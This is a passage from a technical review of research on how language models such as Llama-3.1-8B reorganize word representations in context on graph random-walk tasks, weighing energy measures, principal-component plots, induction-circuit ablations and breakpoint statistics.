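Park and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that representations reorganize as context grows. Their main example places 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid. A random walk moves from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbor. The prompt is the list of words visited and never mentions the grid. In a second version, the words form a ring and the prompt lists random pairs of neighbors. A third version uses a hexagonal lattice.

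Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. At each context length, the researchers averaged each word's activations at a given layer over the last 50 tokens. Some words have not yet appeared early in a prompt, so the researchers ran one prompt starting from each word.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the averaged vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture. In the grid experiment's plots from layer 26, taken after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens, the words gradually move into positions that match the grid. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them.

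To measure the match, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbors:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the averaged vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. For example, if three words in a row are represented by the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 instead of vectors, the energy is 4, because the sum counts each of the two pairs of neighbors twice. If the numbers are 0, 2 and 1, the energy is 10. Low energy means that words close together in the layout have similar representations.

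They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to all valid next words. If "car" sits between "apple" and "bird", for instance, the accuracy at "car" is the probability of "apple" plus the probability of "bird".

As the context grew, the energy fell and accuracy rose. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model learned the layout before it could use it. They report similar results for four other Llama and Gemma models. They also prove that if the vectors minimize the energy without collapsing onto one another, their first two principal components must match a standard way of drawing the graph. The cosine similarity to that drawing, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.93 to 0.95 for the grid and the ring and about 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

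### Copying, breakpoints and graph size

A model could also do well on this task by copying, as an induction circuit does, because any word that followed the current one earlier in the walk is a valid answer. Park and colleagues therefore calculated how accurate a simple copier would be if it answered perfectly once it had seen the current word before. With n words and a context of l tokens, and treating each token as an independent random draw, the probability that the word has appeared is

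p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

A second copier needs to have seen the word twice:

p₂ = p₁ − l (1/n) ((n − 1)/n)^(l−1)

For 50 words, these formulas give:

| Tokens | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen at least once | 18% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| Seen at least twice | 2% | 26% | 60% | 91% |

Neither curve matched the model's accuracy on a 50-word ring or a 25-word grid. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. The researchers fitted a straight line to each phase to find the breakpoint. On hexagonal lattices, the model was generally less accurate than both copiers, which the researchers say may indicate a different process.

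This rules out perfect copying after one or two sightings, but not copying that becomes more reliable with each repetition. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the grid task with models of up to 3 billion parameters and interprets its own reference points more cautiously, as showing when copying an observed next word becomes possible, not how much a model could learn about the graph.

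On larger graphs, the breakpoint came later. Park and colleagues plotted it for grids of 25, 36, 64 and 144 words and found a power law. (The caption calls m the number of words, though an m×m grid has m² of them. A power law in one is also a power law in the other, with a different exponent.)

The simple copier would also produce a power law, so finding one is not enough to show a phase transition. The copier's accuracy depends almost entirely on l/n, the number of tokens per word. With four times as many words, the same accuracy curve is stretched over four times the context length, so any method that finds a breakpoint will find it four times later. This gives a power law with an exponent of 1. An exponent far from 1 would be more informative. The grids also cover a small range, since the largest has less than six times as many words as the smallest.

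### The percolation hypothesis

Park and colleagues suggest that the breakpoint may resemble bond percolation, a model from physics in which links are added at random between unconnected points. At first there are only small clusters. Near a critical number of links, many clusters join and one grows to span much of the graph. This is a second-order transition, in which the largest cluster begins to grow at a definite point, without a jump in size.

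They use graph energy to connect percolation to their principal-component plots. If the model has learned only separate pieces of a graph, it can reach zero energy by giving every word in a piece the same vector. The leading principal components then show which piece a word belongs to, but not where it sits within that piece. On this account, the grid can appear in the plot only after a large connected piece has formed.

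They describe the analogy as "still loose". Real percolation transitions are sharp only on very large graphs, and their graphs are small. They say a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by at least two orders of magnitude, which would mean going from 25 words to 2,500.

The percolation analogy has other problems. Each step of a random walk begins where the last one ended, so the links used so far always form a single connected piece. Separate clusters could form only if the model registered some links and missed others. The ring does use random pairs, but it stays in pieces until nearly every link is present. A 50-word ring with 45 of its 50 links in place is still in five pieces, averaging ten words each. Percolation therefore predicts that the transition will come at a much larger share of links seen on a ring than on a grid with randomly chosen links. That prediction could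 be tested without enormous graphs.

### "Sudden" and "continuously develops"

The paper describes its results in different ways. The abstract reports a "sudden re-organization" of representations. In the caption of the main plot of energy and accuracy, the model "continuously develops" its representation of the task. In the appendix, captions for the accuracy curves refer to an "abrupt, discontinuous change" in performance. But the evidence for the breakpoint is a change in slope, and the paper compares the breakpoint to a second-order transition, which involves no jump.

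The criticism of scoring rules by Schaeffer and colleagues isn't enough to dismiss this result, because accuracy here is the summed probability of all valid next words and doesn't depend on an exact match or the model's top choice. That sum could still follow an S-shaped curve while the underlying evidence grows steadily, so it would help to plot the log-odds of valid next words versus all other tokens.

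As in the earlier multiple-choice example, a model can improve on this measure just by learning which words can be answers. On the 4×4 grid, a model that knows the 16 words but nothing about their layout would score about 19% by guessing. A slow phase followed by a fast one could therefore occur even if the model gradually learned the words first and then gradually learned the links. Dividing the probability of the valid neighbors by the probability of all the words in the graph would separate learning the links from learning the words.

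The fitting method could also create an apparent breakpoint. The researchers fitted their two lines against the logarithm of context length, and a steady rise looks bent on that axis, as the previous section explained. Two straight lines fitted to a bent curve will usually meet near the bend, even if nothing changes there. The simple copier's formula has no special point, yet with 50 words its accuracy rises by 16 percentage points between 1 and 10 tokens and by 68 points between 10 and 100. To support a real break, the two-line fit would have to predict new data better than a smooth curve, and the breakpoint would have to remain when the lines are fitted against context length itself.

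### When principal components trade places

The next two effects come from this report's own analysis, not from the paper. For the first, which concerns the pictures, suppose the averaged vectors vary in two unrelated directions. One reflects the words' ordinary meanings and has a fixed variance of 1.0. The other reflects the layout in the prompt, and its variance rises steadily from 0.9 to 1.1 as the context grows.

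The first principal component is whichever direction has the larger variance. It follows the ordinary meanings until the two variances are equal, then turns 90 degrees to follow the layout. The layout's variance grows at the same rate before and after the switch. If the two directions are slightly correlated, with a covariance of 0.01, the turn is continuous but still quick. The component has turned 22.5 degrees when the layout's variance is 0.98, and 67.5 degrees when it is 1.02.

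A plot of the first two principal components can also change suddenly when the third component overtakes the second in variance. The grid layout might grow for hundreds of tokens without appearing in the plot, then replace one of the axes within a few more. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the geometry to attention heads that are active from the beginning of the prompt, but leaves open why the grid becomes clearly visible only after many tokens. This switch between components might be part of the reason.

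The weekday experiment shows that a plot of the first two principal components can leave out a new structure. Language models already represent the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues rearranged the days on a new ring and built the prompt from random pairs of days that were adjacent on it. The first two components still showed the usual order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. In Llama-3.2-1B, a ring of ordinary words appeared in the second and third components.

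In the weekday experiment, the model's predictions did change. They first followed the real order of the days, but that tendency dropped very quickly, then faded slowly, and eventually the model followed the new order. The model's behavior can therefore reflect a new structure that hasn't taken over the leading components. A switch in those components, if one occurred, might not coincide with any change in behavior.

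The total Dirichlet energy adds up all directions regardless of their ranking, so this kind of switch doesn't affect it. However, directions with a large variance count for more, so an old structure can hide a new one. When Park and colleagues calculated the energy separately for each pair of components in the weekday experiment, they found the decrease in the third and fourth.

Separate calculations like this work best if the directions stay the same at every context length, because otherwise "the third component" may refer to different directions at different lengths. The directions also have to come from the same arrangement of words. In Jack Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), ten walks with the same words in the same places gave very similar pairs of leading directions in Llama-3.1-8B, but the pairs barely aligned when the same words were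 moved to new places.

A researcher can also use a measure that ignores the ranking of components, so that it doesn't jump merely because two of them swap ranks. One such measure is effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions that share the variance. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that it fell as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, but the study used only five context lengths, too few to establish whether the fall was smooth.

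### Noise in averaged representations

The second effect concerns the energy. A word's activations vary from one occurrence to the next, partly because they also carry information about the preceding word. An average over a few occurrences therefore differs from the word's long-run average, and these random differences push the averaged vectors apart. If each word has k independent occurrences and σ² is the variance of its activations, summed over all dimensions, then the expected squared distance between two averages is

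‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + 2σ²/k

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the long-run averages. The second term shrinks as k grows, so the energy falls even if the long-run averages never move.

This matters most for the first 50 tokens, while the averaging window is still filling. With 16 prompts and 16 words, each word's average includes about one occurrence per token of context, up to about 50, so the noise term falls from 2σ² to 0.04σ² over the first 50 tokens and then levels off. Those 50 tokens take up more than half of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000. The falling noise could partly explain a decrease in energy that ends before accuracy rises, but a decrease after 50 tokens would need another explanation.

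One way to try to remove the problem is to divide the energy by the overall spread of the vectors. Lepori and colleagues divide the sum for neighboring words by the sum for all pairs. On a 4×4 grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbors, so words that are all equally far apart score 0.20. Words in a perfect flat grid score about 0.04. If there is no structure, noise leaves the expected score at about 0.20, so the ratio improves on the raw energy.

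But if there is already some structure, noise can make it seem to develop over time. Suppose that the long-run averages form a perfect grid from the first token, with neighbors one unit apart, and that σ² is 50. The normalized energy then changes as follows:

| Tokens | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences per word | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Normalized energy | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

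The score falls by more than half while the true layout stays the same. The value of σ² is invented, so the table shows only that the effect is possible, not how large it was in the experiment. If a word's occurrences within a prompt resemble one another, the noise will fall more slowly than in the table.

The energy also falls if all the vectors shrink or collapse to a single point, because every distance gets smaller. Halving every vector, for example, would reduce the energy by three quarters without changing the arrangement. To check for this, Park and colleagues centered the vectors, divided them by their standard deviation and recalculated the energy. The results were similar but noisier, especially for rings, which is good evidence that shrinking didn't cause the decrease. The check doesn't rule out the averaging effect, because the vectors in the table would still show it after standardization.

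Comparing averages over the same number of occurrences would help. Ransome uses the last four occurrences of each word, partly because a 50-token window contains some words more often than others. Once every word has appeared four times, the noise term stays at about σ²/2, unless σ² itself changes. Another solution is to split each word's occurrences in half, calculate the difference between two words in each half, and multiply the two differences. If the noise in the halves is independent, it cancels on average.

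### Disagreement between measures

Energies normalized in different ways can't be compared directly. Park and colleagues' plots for the grid run from about 0.01 to 0.05, while Kowalyshyn and colleagues use another normalization and report values of around 0.8. *Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026), which studies a different kind of graph model, notes that the energy depends on the scale of the features and the geometry of the layer as well as on the graph, so it compares energies only within one experimental setup.

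Graph energy and principal components can also give different results. As the context grew to 1,400 tokens, Kowalyshyn and colleagues saw a ring become clearly visible in the first two principal components. They conclude that the internal geometry changes together with behavior. But their normalized energy, which should fall as the ring develops, rose from 0.785 to 0.828. This increase is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.076, so the energy shows no clear change.

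Under their formula, a perfect 16-word ring in two dimensions would score 0.08, and words all equally far from one another would score 1.07. If a third of the variance formed a perfect ring and the rest had no structure, the score would be about 0.84. A clear ring can therefore appear in the picture while the energy, which includes every direction, stays high. The ring is present, but the energy suggests that it accounts for a minority of the variation among the words.

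Lepori and colleagues add a second measure, the correlation between how far apart two words' representations are and how many steps separate the words in the layout. Scaling all the representations up or down doesn't affect it. Both measures generally improved as the context grew, but there were exceptions. For Gemma 3 4B on a 5×5 grid, the correlation rose although the overall pattern was less orderly. For OLMo 2 13B, the structure of a 16-word line formed quickly but collapsed much later in the context, so its formation is hard to describe as a permanent switch between phases.

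### Sudden changes inside the averaging window

The 50-token window can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose every word's representation switches to a new position at token 300. Right after the switch, nearly all the activations in the window are old. About half are new at token 325, and all are new by token 350. The averaged vectors therefore move gradually over 50 tokens even though the representations changed in a single step. On the published type of graph, with a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000 tokens, those 50 tokens take up about 2% of the width, so the change would look sudden again.

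The steepness of the energy curve therefore doesn't show whether the model switched suddenly or changed over dozens of tokens. To find out, a researcher would need to look at individual activations just before and after the supposed switch, without averaging across it.

There is also a theoretical case for gradual change. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, analyze this task in a simplified model with many layers. (Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original experiment.) Within each layer, the representation of a word approaches a limit that depends only on the word. At position k in the context, its distance from that limit is at most

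γ / √k

where γ is a constant. Across layers, the limits come to reflect the graph. This accounts for a decrease in energy that never reaches zero, and the bound has no critical context length.

However, the formula gives only a maximum distance, and the actual distance could drop suddenly while staying below it. Yang and colleagues also assume the attention pattern instead of deriving it from the representations. They report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. If the attention pattern itself changed abruptly at some context length, their theory would not predict the change. The theory shows that a layout can emerge without a sudden switch, but not that Llama-3.1-8B learns it that way.

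## Testing whether the internal change causes the behavior

In the grid experiment, graph energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the representations reorganize in a way that "allows the model to perform well" on the task. But the two changes may have a common cause, with neither affecting the other. If so, preventing the reorganization would not stop accuracy from rising.

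In this task, the obvious common cause is the number of links in the prompt. Each step of the walk shows the model one link between neighboring words. A model that only copies earlier transitions improves as it sees more of them, and the averaged representations could come to resemble the grid for the same reason. Each link takes longer to appear on a larger grid, which delays both changes, so even a matching delay across many graph sizes would not show that one causes the other. The order of the two changes is also weak evidence, because one measure may need fewer repetitions than the other before it changes.

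Research on training has relied on a similar argument. Induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues discuss in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), form at about the time a network's loss drops sharply. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues note in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026) that many researchers cite this coincidence as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning in general. They question whether that conclusion extends to tasks that copying can't solve.

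To find out whether the grid causes the predictions, a researcher has to change the grid and see what happens to the predictions.

### Removing and copying activations

Ablation removes part of the model's computation. A researcher can set an attention head's output to zero, or delete chosen directions from a representation h. If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions of length one, then

h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − (h · u₂)u₂

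has nothing left along either of them. If accuracy falls, the predictions may depend on what those directions carried. It may also fall because later layers receive activations unlike any they normally get. For this reason, researchers also remove something comparable that should be irrelevant, and check that accuracy holds up.

Activation copying, often called patching, puts activations from one run of the model into another. The natural pair here is a 100-token prompt and a 1,400-token prompt, both from the same grid and both ending in "apple". The researcher copies the activation of the final "apple" from the long run into the short run at the same layer, then runs the remaining layers.

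| Experiment | Accuracy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the grid directions in the long run | Falls | The predictions use something in those directions |
| Delete the grid directions in the long run | Holds | The model doesn't need them, or other parts compensate |
| Copy the grid part of the activation into the short run | Rises | It carries information that the short run lacked |
| Copy the grid part of the activation into the short run | Stays low | The grid is not enough without other changes |

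The choice of layer strongly affects what the test can show. If the researcher copies the whole activation at the last layer, the short run will always give the long run's answer, however the model computed it. If the researcher copies it at an early layer, later attention heads still attend to the 100 tokens of the short prompt, so a failure to improve may only mean that the rest of the evidence is missing.

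Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe principal-component plots and behavior as only correlational evidence. They copied activations between runs on different graphs instead of runs of different lengths. They measured the model's preference by comparing the logits of words that are neighbors in one graph with those of words that are neighbors in the other, then scored how far the copied activation moved this preference. A score of 0 means that it did not move, and 1 means that it fully matched the other run's preference. If the preference is −2 in the ring run and 3 in the grid run, and copying moves the ring run's preference to 1, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

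They also steered the model with the average difference between the two graphs' activations. As controls, they used a random vector of the same length and a vector computed the same way after shuffling the graph labels. The second control tests whether the procedure itself produces an effect. These are good controls, but they can't show that the model uses a map. A circuit that copies earlier transitions also has to write its candidates for the next word into the final activation, so copying that activation would transfer the circuit's answer too.

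### Moving a word to another place on the grid

Park and colleagues ran their own intervention, which they describe in an appendix as a proof of concept. They tried to move the activation of the last word in a prompt to another word's place in the graph. They defined that place as the average of the other word's activations over the most recent 200 tokens. They then changed the last word's activation along the first two or three principal components to match that average, and left everything else unchanged.

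If the components act as coordinates, the model should now predict neighbors of the target instead of neighbors of the word it was given. The researchers tested every possible target in each of 1,000 random contexts. The next table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbor of the target.

| Change to the activation | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
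| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

The first row is above zero because a word can be a neighbor of both the original place and the target. The total probability of the target's neighbors also rose by similar amounts, from 0.20 to 0.60 on the ring and from 0.16 to 0.55 on the grid with two components, so top-choice scoring did not create the effect.

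So the leading components do affect predictions. Park and colleagues claim only that these components have "some" causal role and don't fully explain the output. Two coordinates are enough to locate a word on a grid or a ring, yet adding a third component raised the score by 11 points on the grid and 16 on the ring, so the components may carry more than a position. Moving "apple" towards the average for "sand" might make later layers treat it as "sand". A circuit that copies whatever followed "sand" earlier would then produce the right neighbors without using a map.

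*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, beyond a certain depth, the angles between representations come to reflect how similar the models' next-token predictions are, and that this structure gives control over the predicted token. Changing a late-layer representation might therefore set the prediction fairly directly. But similar predictions can't fully explain the grid picture, because neighboring words on a grid never share a neighbor. Similar predictions would bring together words two steps apart, not adjacent ones.

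The appendix gives one set of averages rather than separate results for each context length. The intervention therefore can't show at what context length the components began to matter, or whether that coincided with the faster rise in accuracy.

### The induction-circuit explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 blog post by Andy Arditi for the machine-learning conference ICLR, offers a simpler account. An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. When "bird" follows "apple", a previous-token head copies information about "apple" into the representation of "bird". The next time "apple" appears, an induction head attends to the position that carries this information and raises the probability of "bird". On a random walk, this copying always gives a valid answer, and with enough repetitions the model can spread its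 probability over all the neighbors.

Arditi looked for these heads in Llama-3.1-8B by running the model on 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again. A head scored highly as a previous-token head if it attended to the token immediately before the current one. It scored highly as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended 31 positions back, to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. He ranked all 1,024 heads on both scores and set the outputs of up to 32 at a time to zero. He then measured accuracy as Park and colleagues did, on 16 walks over the 4×4 grid, one from each starting position.

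| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

The random-head figure is an average over four sets, none of which contained any of the top 32 heads of either kind. The two ablations also changed the learning curves differently. Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but kept rising as the context grew, whereas it levelled off without the previous-token heads.

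Removing 32 induction heads left the grid visible in the principal-component plot, even though accuracy dropped to 40%, so a visible grid is not enough for good predictions. Removing 32 previous-token heads destroyed both the grid and most of the accuracy. This second result fits two explanations equally well. These heads could produce the grid as a byproduct and separately supply the copying circuit, or they could produce a grid that the model then uses.

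The control also leaves some doubt about how specific the damage is to graph tracing. Previous-token heads probably matter much more for ordinary text than random heads do, so removing 32 of them may harm the model in many ways at once. Testing the same ablations on an unrelated task would show how much of the loss is specific to graph tracing. And 40% is still about twice the 19% a model would get by guessing among the 16 words, so either other heads can also copy or something besides copying contributes.

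### How one round of mixing draws a grid

Arditi's explanation of the picture starts with the previous-token heads, which mix each word's representation with that of the word before it. In a random walk, the word before is always a neighbor, so the average representation of "apple" over many occurrences is a blend of "apple" and its neighbors.

To see whether blending alone could produce the grid, he gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers. A plot of their first two principal components showed a shapeless cloud. He then applied one step of mixing:

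ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σ eⱼ

Here eᵢ is the random vector for word i, and the sum runs over N(i), the set of word i's neighbors. A plot of the new vectors showed a clear 4×4 grid.

The effect on distances is modest. Take a large grid, where words away from the edge have four neighbors each, and measure squared distances in units of a random vector's squared length:

| Position of the two words | Before mixing | After mixing |
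|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | 2 | 1.5 |
| Diagonal | 2 | 2.25 |
| Two steps apart in a straight line | 2 | 2.38 |
| Three or more steps apart | 2 | 2.5 |

After mixing, you can no longer tell from the distances whether a word is three steps away or ten. The global layout appears because mixing cancels some patterns across the grid and strengthens others. In each of the 4,096 dimensions, each of the 16 words has a random value. Part of that randomness is a checkerboard pattern, in which each word's value is the opposite of its neighbors' values, and mixing cancels this part completely. Another part changes slowly from left to right, so each word's value is close to its neighbors' values, and mixing strengthens this part.

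On the 4×4 grid, one step multiplies the smoothest left-to-right and top-to-bottom patterns by about 1.8 each, and the next strongest pattern that varies across the words by 1.5. The left-to-right and top-to-bottom patterns end up with the most variance, so the first two principal components are the horizontal and vertical positions, even though nothing in this process has to represent the grid as a whole.

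The real model's activations show signs of the same mixing. When Arditi plotted 200 individual activations instead of averages, those for "math" clustered by the preceding word. "Math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and "math" after "egg" lay between those for "egg" and "math".

But the toy model shows only that mixing could be enough. Arditi acknowledges that a real attention head passes the previous token's activation through a matrix that keeps only part of the information, and that many heads and layers then transform it further.

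### Why the grid appears late

Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so Arditi acknowledges that mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear so late.

Part of the delay occurs because, early on, many words have appeared after only one or two of their neighbors, so their averages are lopsided. A 4×4 grid has 48 ordered pairs of neighbors, and each step of a long walk is equally likely to show any of them. If we treat the steps as independent, a given pair has a 65% chance of having appeared after 50 tokens, 88% after 100 and nearly 99% after 200. In Park and colleagues' plots, however, the layout was still becoming more regular between 200 and 1,400 tokens, when hardly any pairs were missing.

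Arditi suggests that Yang and colleagues' theory may give a fuller account. In their simplified model, attention blends a word with the one just before it and also averages over many earlier occurrences of the word and its neighbors. The average gets less noisy as these occurrences accumulate. Their bound on the remaining error falls by a little more than 60% between 200 and 1,400 tokens.

Each layer then mixes the output of the layer below, so the smooth patterns grow stronger relative to the others with each layer. With the toy model's factors, the strength of the left-to-right pattern relative to the next strongest grows by about 19% in one round and more than fivefold in ten. Yang and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.1-8B. After they adjusted for overall scale, the total energy fell from layer to layer, but the energy in the two smoothest directions rose, as the theory predicts. They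 conclude that repeated averaging causes both the falling energy and the grid, and that the model doesn't organize its representations in order to reduce the energy.

This only partly fills the gap. It gives a good reason why the picture should keep improving for hundreds of tokens, but the bound contains constants that nobody has worked out for a real model, so we can't use it to predict whether the grid should become visible at token 100 or token 1,000.

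They also tested the model on walks that jumped to a random word 1% of the time. With a long enough context, the model's predictions contained essentially none of these false links. A map that corrects errors could explain this result, but so could copying. If "apple" has appeared 100 times and has four neighbors, each neighbor has followed it about 25 times and a random word perhaps once. Copying the most common successors would therefore leave out the false link.

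### Deleting the grid directions

Ransome ran a more direct test of whether the grid is a byproduct. He took the two leading directions from each of his ten walks over the same layout and combined them into three directions, which captured 93.3% of the variation among them. Deleting those three directions from Llama-3.1-8B's activations reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%. Accuracy was 89.7% when he deleted three random directions instead.

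Removing three of 4,096 dimensions lowered accuracy by 20 points, which is strong evidence that the geometry plays some role. However, the model kept about 70% of its improvement over guessing. Ransome suggests the remaining accuracy might depend on parts of the representation that his three directions missed.

Ransome also removed the top 32 of what he calls "copy heads", and accuracy fell to 28%. Deleting the grid directions as well lowered it to 20%, barely above guessing. He infers that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help the model, rather than a side effect. By "copy heads" he appears to mean previous-token heads, because his accuracies closely match Arditi's for those. He also credits Arditi with finding that removing induction heads destroys the geometry, but Arditi's post reports the opposite.

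That reading is reasonable, but the random control is weak because deleting three random directions out of 4,096 removes almost none of the variation between words. A fairer control would delete three directions that have as much variance as the grid directions but no relation to the layout.

Even if intervening on the grid directions changes the model's behavior, that wouldn't tell us whether the model uses the grid as a map. If Arditi is right, those directions contain information about the current word and the one before it, and an induction circuit needs both to find earlier transitions. Deleting the directions would then damage the copying even if the model never uses the grid itself. The grid may be a byproduct of activations that do affect behavior, since the same activations can help a copying circuit find a match and also form a grid when averaged and plotted.

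### Tasks that copying cannot solve

On random walks, a model can reach the same answers by copying earlier transitions or by using a map. To tell these apart, researchers need a question whose answer never appears as a transition in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues designed a task that does this, which they call adaptive world modeling. After a random walk, the prompt gives six or ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the map, and then asks for the answer to a new word. Words that far apart are never adjacent in the walk, so recalling what followed the new word earlier doesn't help.

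The researchers tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 13B, using 1,000 assignments of words to places for each condition. The models did poorly on most versions. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for one-step and two-step rules on the 4×4 layout. For the one-step rule, that is hardly better than the 33% a model would get by picking at random among the neighbors it had seen. Picking among those neighbors can't produce the two-step result, so these models may have made some limited use of the layout.

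Some models scored above 75% on the same 4×4 tasks when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rules themselves were not too hard. Neither longer walks nor showing the models solved versions of the whole task first helped.

Lepori and colleagues then found that the representations of words matched the layout less well inside the examples of the rule than in the walk. Neighbor mixing could explain this, since the word before a given word in those examples is often not its neighbor. An induction circuit could explain their earlier finding that models struggle when formatting tokens separate the walk from the reply. The circuit looks up what followed the current token earlier in the context, and when the reply begins, the current token is a formatting token, not the last word of the walk. Both explanations are inferences, because Lepori and colleagues did not ablate any heads.

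Cases where a layout formed and later broke down could provide another test. For OLMo 2 13B, the representation of the 16-word line was at its best after about 150 pairs when the list was in the model's own reply, compared with 1,200 for the largest Gemma. If OLMo's predictions stayed accurate after the line collapsed, the line could not have been necessary for them. This remains an open question because Lepori and colleagues ran their main tests at the length with the clearest layout, and their longer next-word tests used only the format in which models already did badly.

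They also tried four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the rules almost perfectly when the prompt described the layout. Newer models may do better. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the activations of these four models.

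A later paper, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), adapts the task and reaches the more favorable conclusion stated in its title. This seems to conflict with the results of Lepori and colleagues, whose prompts also contained demonstrations. The paper usefully distinguishes constructing a representation from using it to predict, and it counts something as a world representation only if it contributes causally to the model's predictions. In Park and colleagues' task, the walk that supplies the information is also the test, which makes it hard to tell construction from use.

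Representations that change in context may affect behavior more in other settings. Arditi cites work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt override a word's usual meaning and affect what the model does with it.

### What the visible grid proves

In graph tracing, the grid visible in the averaged activations shows that they contain information about which words are neighbors. The interventions show that some of the directions in which the grid appears affect the model's prediction of the next word. They do not establish that the model uses a map to make that prediction, because a copying circuit would need much of the same information.

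There is weaker evidence that the reorganization causes accuracy to rise faster. Llama-3.1-8B can show the grid and still predict badly, and it can predict fairly well without the three directions in which the grid is clearest. To show causation, a researcher would have to change when the grid forms without changing the evidence in the prompt, and find that the faster rise in accuracy shifts with it.

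## Tests that separate a steep readout from a reorganization

Interventions of this kind require access to a model's activations and a good guess about which part to change. Some tests need only the model's output probabilities. These tests can't identify a mechanism, but they can show whether steadily accumulating evidence is enough to explain a steep curve.

### Comparing curves for single prompts

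A researcher can extend a prompt by one example at a time, record the log-odds of the two competing answers after each addition, and compare how well three formulas fit the results, one for each main possibility. If evidence accumulates steadily, the best fit should be the smooth formula b + γN^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. This is a straight line when α is 0. If the model switches suddenly, the best fit should be a step formula, which has one constant value up to some example and another afterwards. If the rate of learning changes, the best fit should be a breakpoint formula, which joins two straight lines with different slopes.

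The breakpoint formula has four parameters and the others have three. An extra parameter usually gives a closer fit even when it corresponds to nothing real, so the comparison needs a penalty. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For n measurements with normally distributed errors, it is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where RSS is the sum of the squared errors, k is the number of parameters, and lower is better. With 40 measurements, one more parameter costs 3.7 points. The breakpoint formula then wins only if its RSS is at least 9% lower than that of the smooth one.

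Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, made a comparison like this for learning over time. They had 99 people learn which of two keys to press for a cloud of moving dots. At first only the direction of motion predicted the right key. Later, without any announcement, the color of the dots predicted it too. The researchers also trained 99 tiny neural networks on the same task, giving each network one number for motion and one for color. They then examined trials where the motion was very hard to judge, because a large improvement on those trials had to come from using color.

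When a straight line, a step and a sigmoid were fitted to each accuracy curve, the sigmoid did best for both people and networks. Its average BIC for the networks was −10, compared with −9 for the straight line. A one-point difference is weak evidence about any single network, so the clear preference for the sigmoid comes from combining all 99.

To find out how steep a curve could get by chance, Löwe and colleagues also ran controls in which color never became useful, fitted sigmoids to them, and took the steepest slope as a threshold. About half of the people (49 of 99) and half of the networks (46 of 99) exceeded it. The human control group had only 20 people, so a person unaffected by color had a 1 in 21 chance of being steeper than all of them, and about five of the 99 people could have passed by luck. The networks had 99 controls, which reduces the expected number to about one. A test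 of context length could use random sequences like those in the coin-flip study as controls, but it would need many of them.

The networks learned by one gradual rule throughout, so the sigmoid and the steep slope were not evidence of a special mechanism for sudden learning. Each input was multiplied by a weight and by a gate. While color was useless, a penalty kept its gate near zero, and in some networks its weight grew without affecting the output. Once color became useful, the gate and the weight each grew faster as the other got larger.

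Even so, the networks that switched ended up computing their answers differently. By the end, their color gates averaged 0.7, and their motion gates had fallen from about 0.5 to 0.2. A gradual rule can therefore produce a reorganization, and evidence for either isn't evidence against the other.

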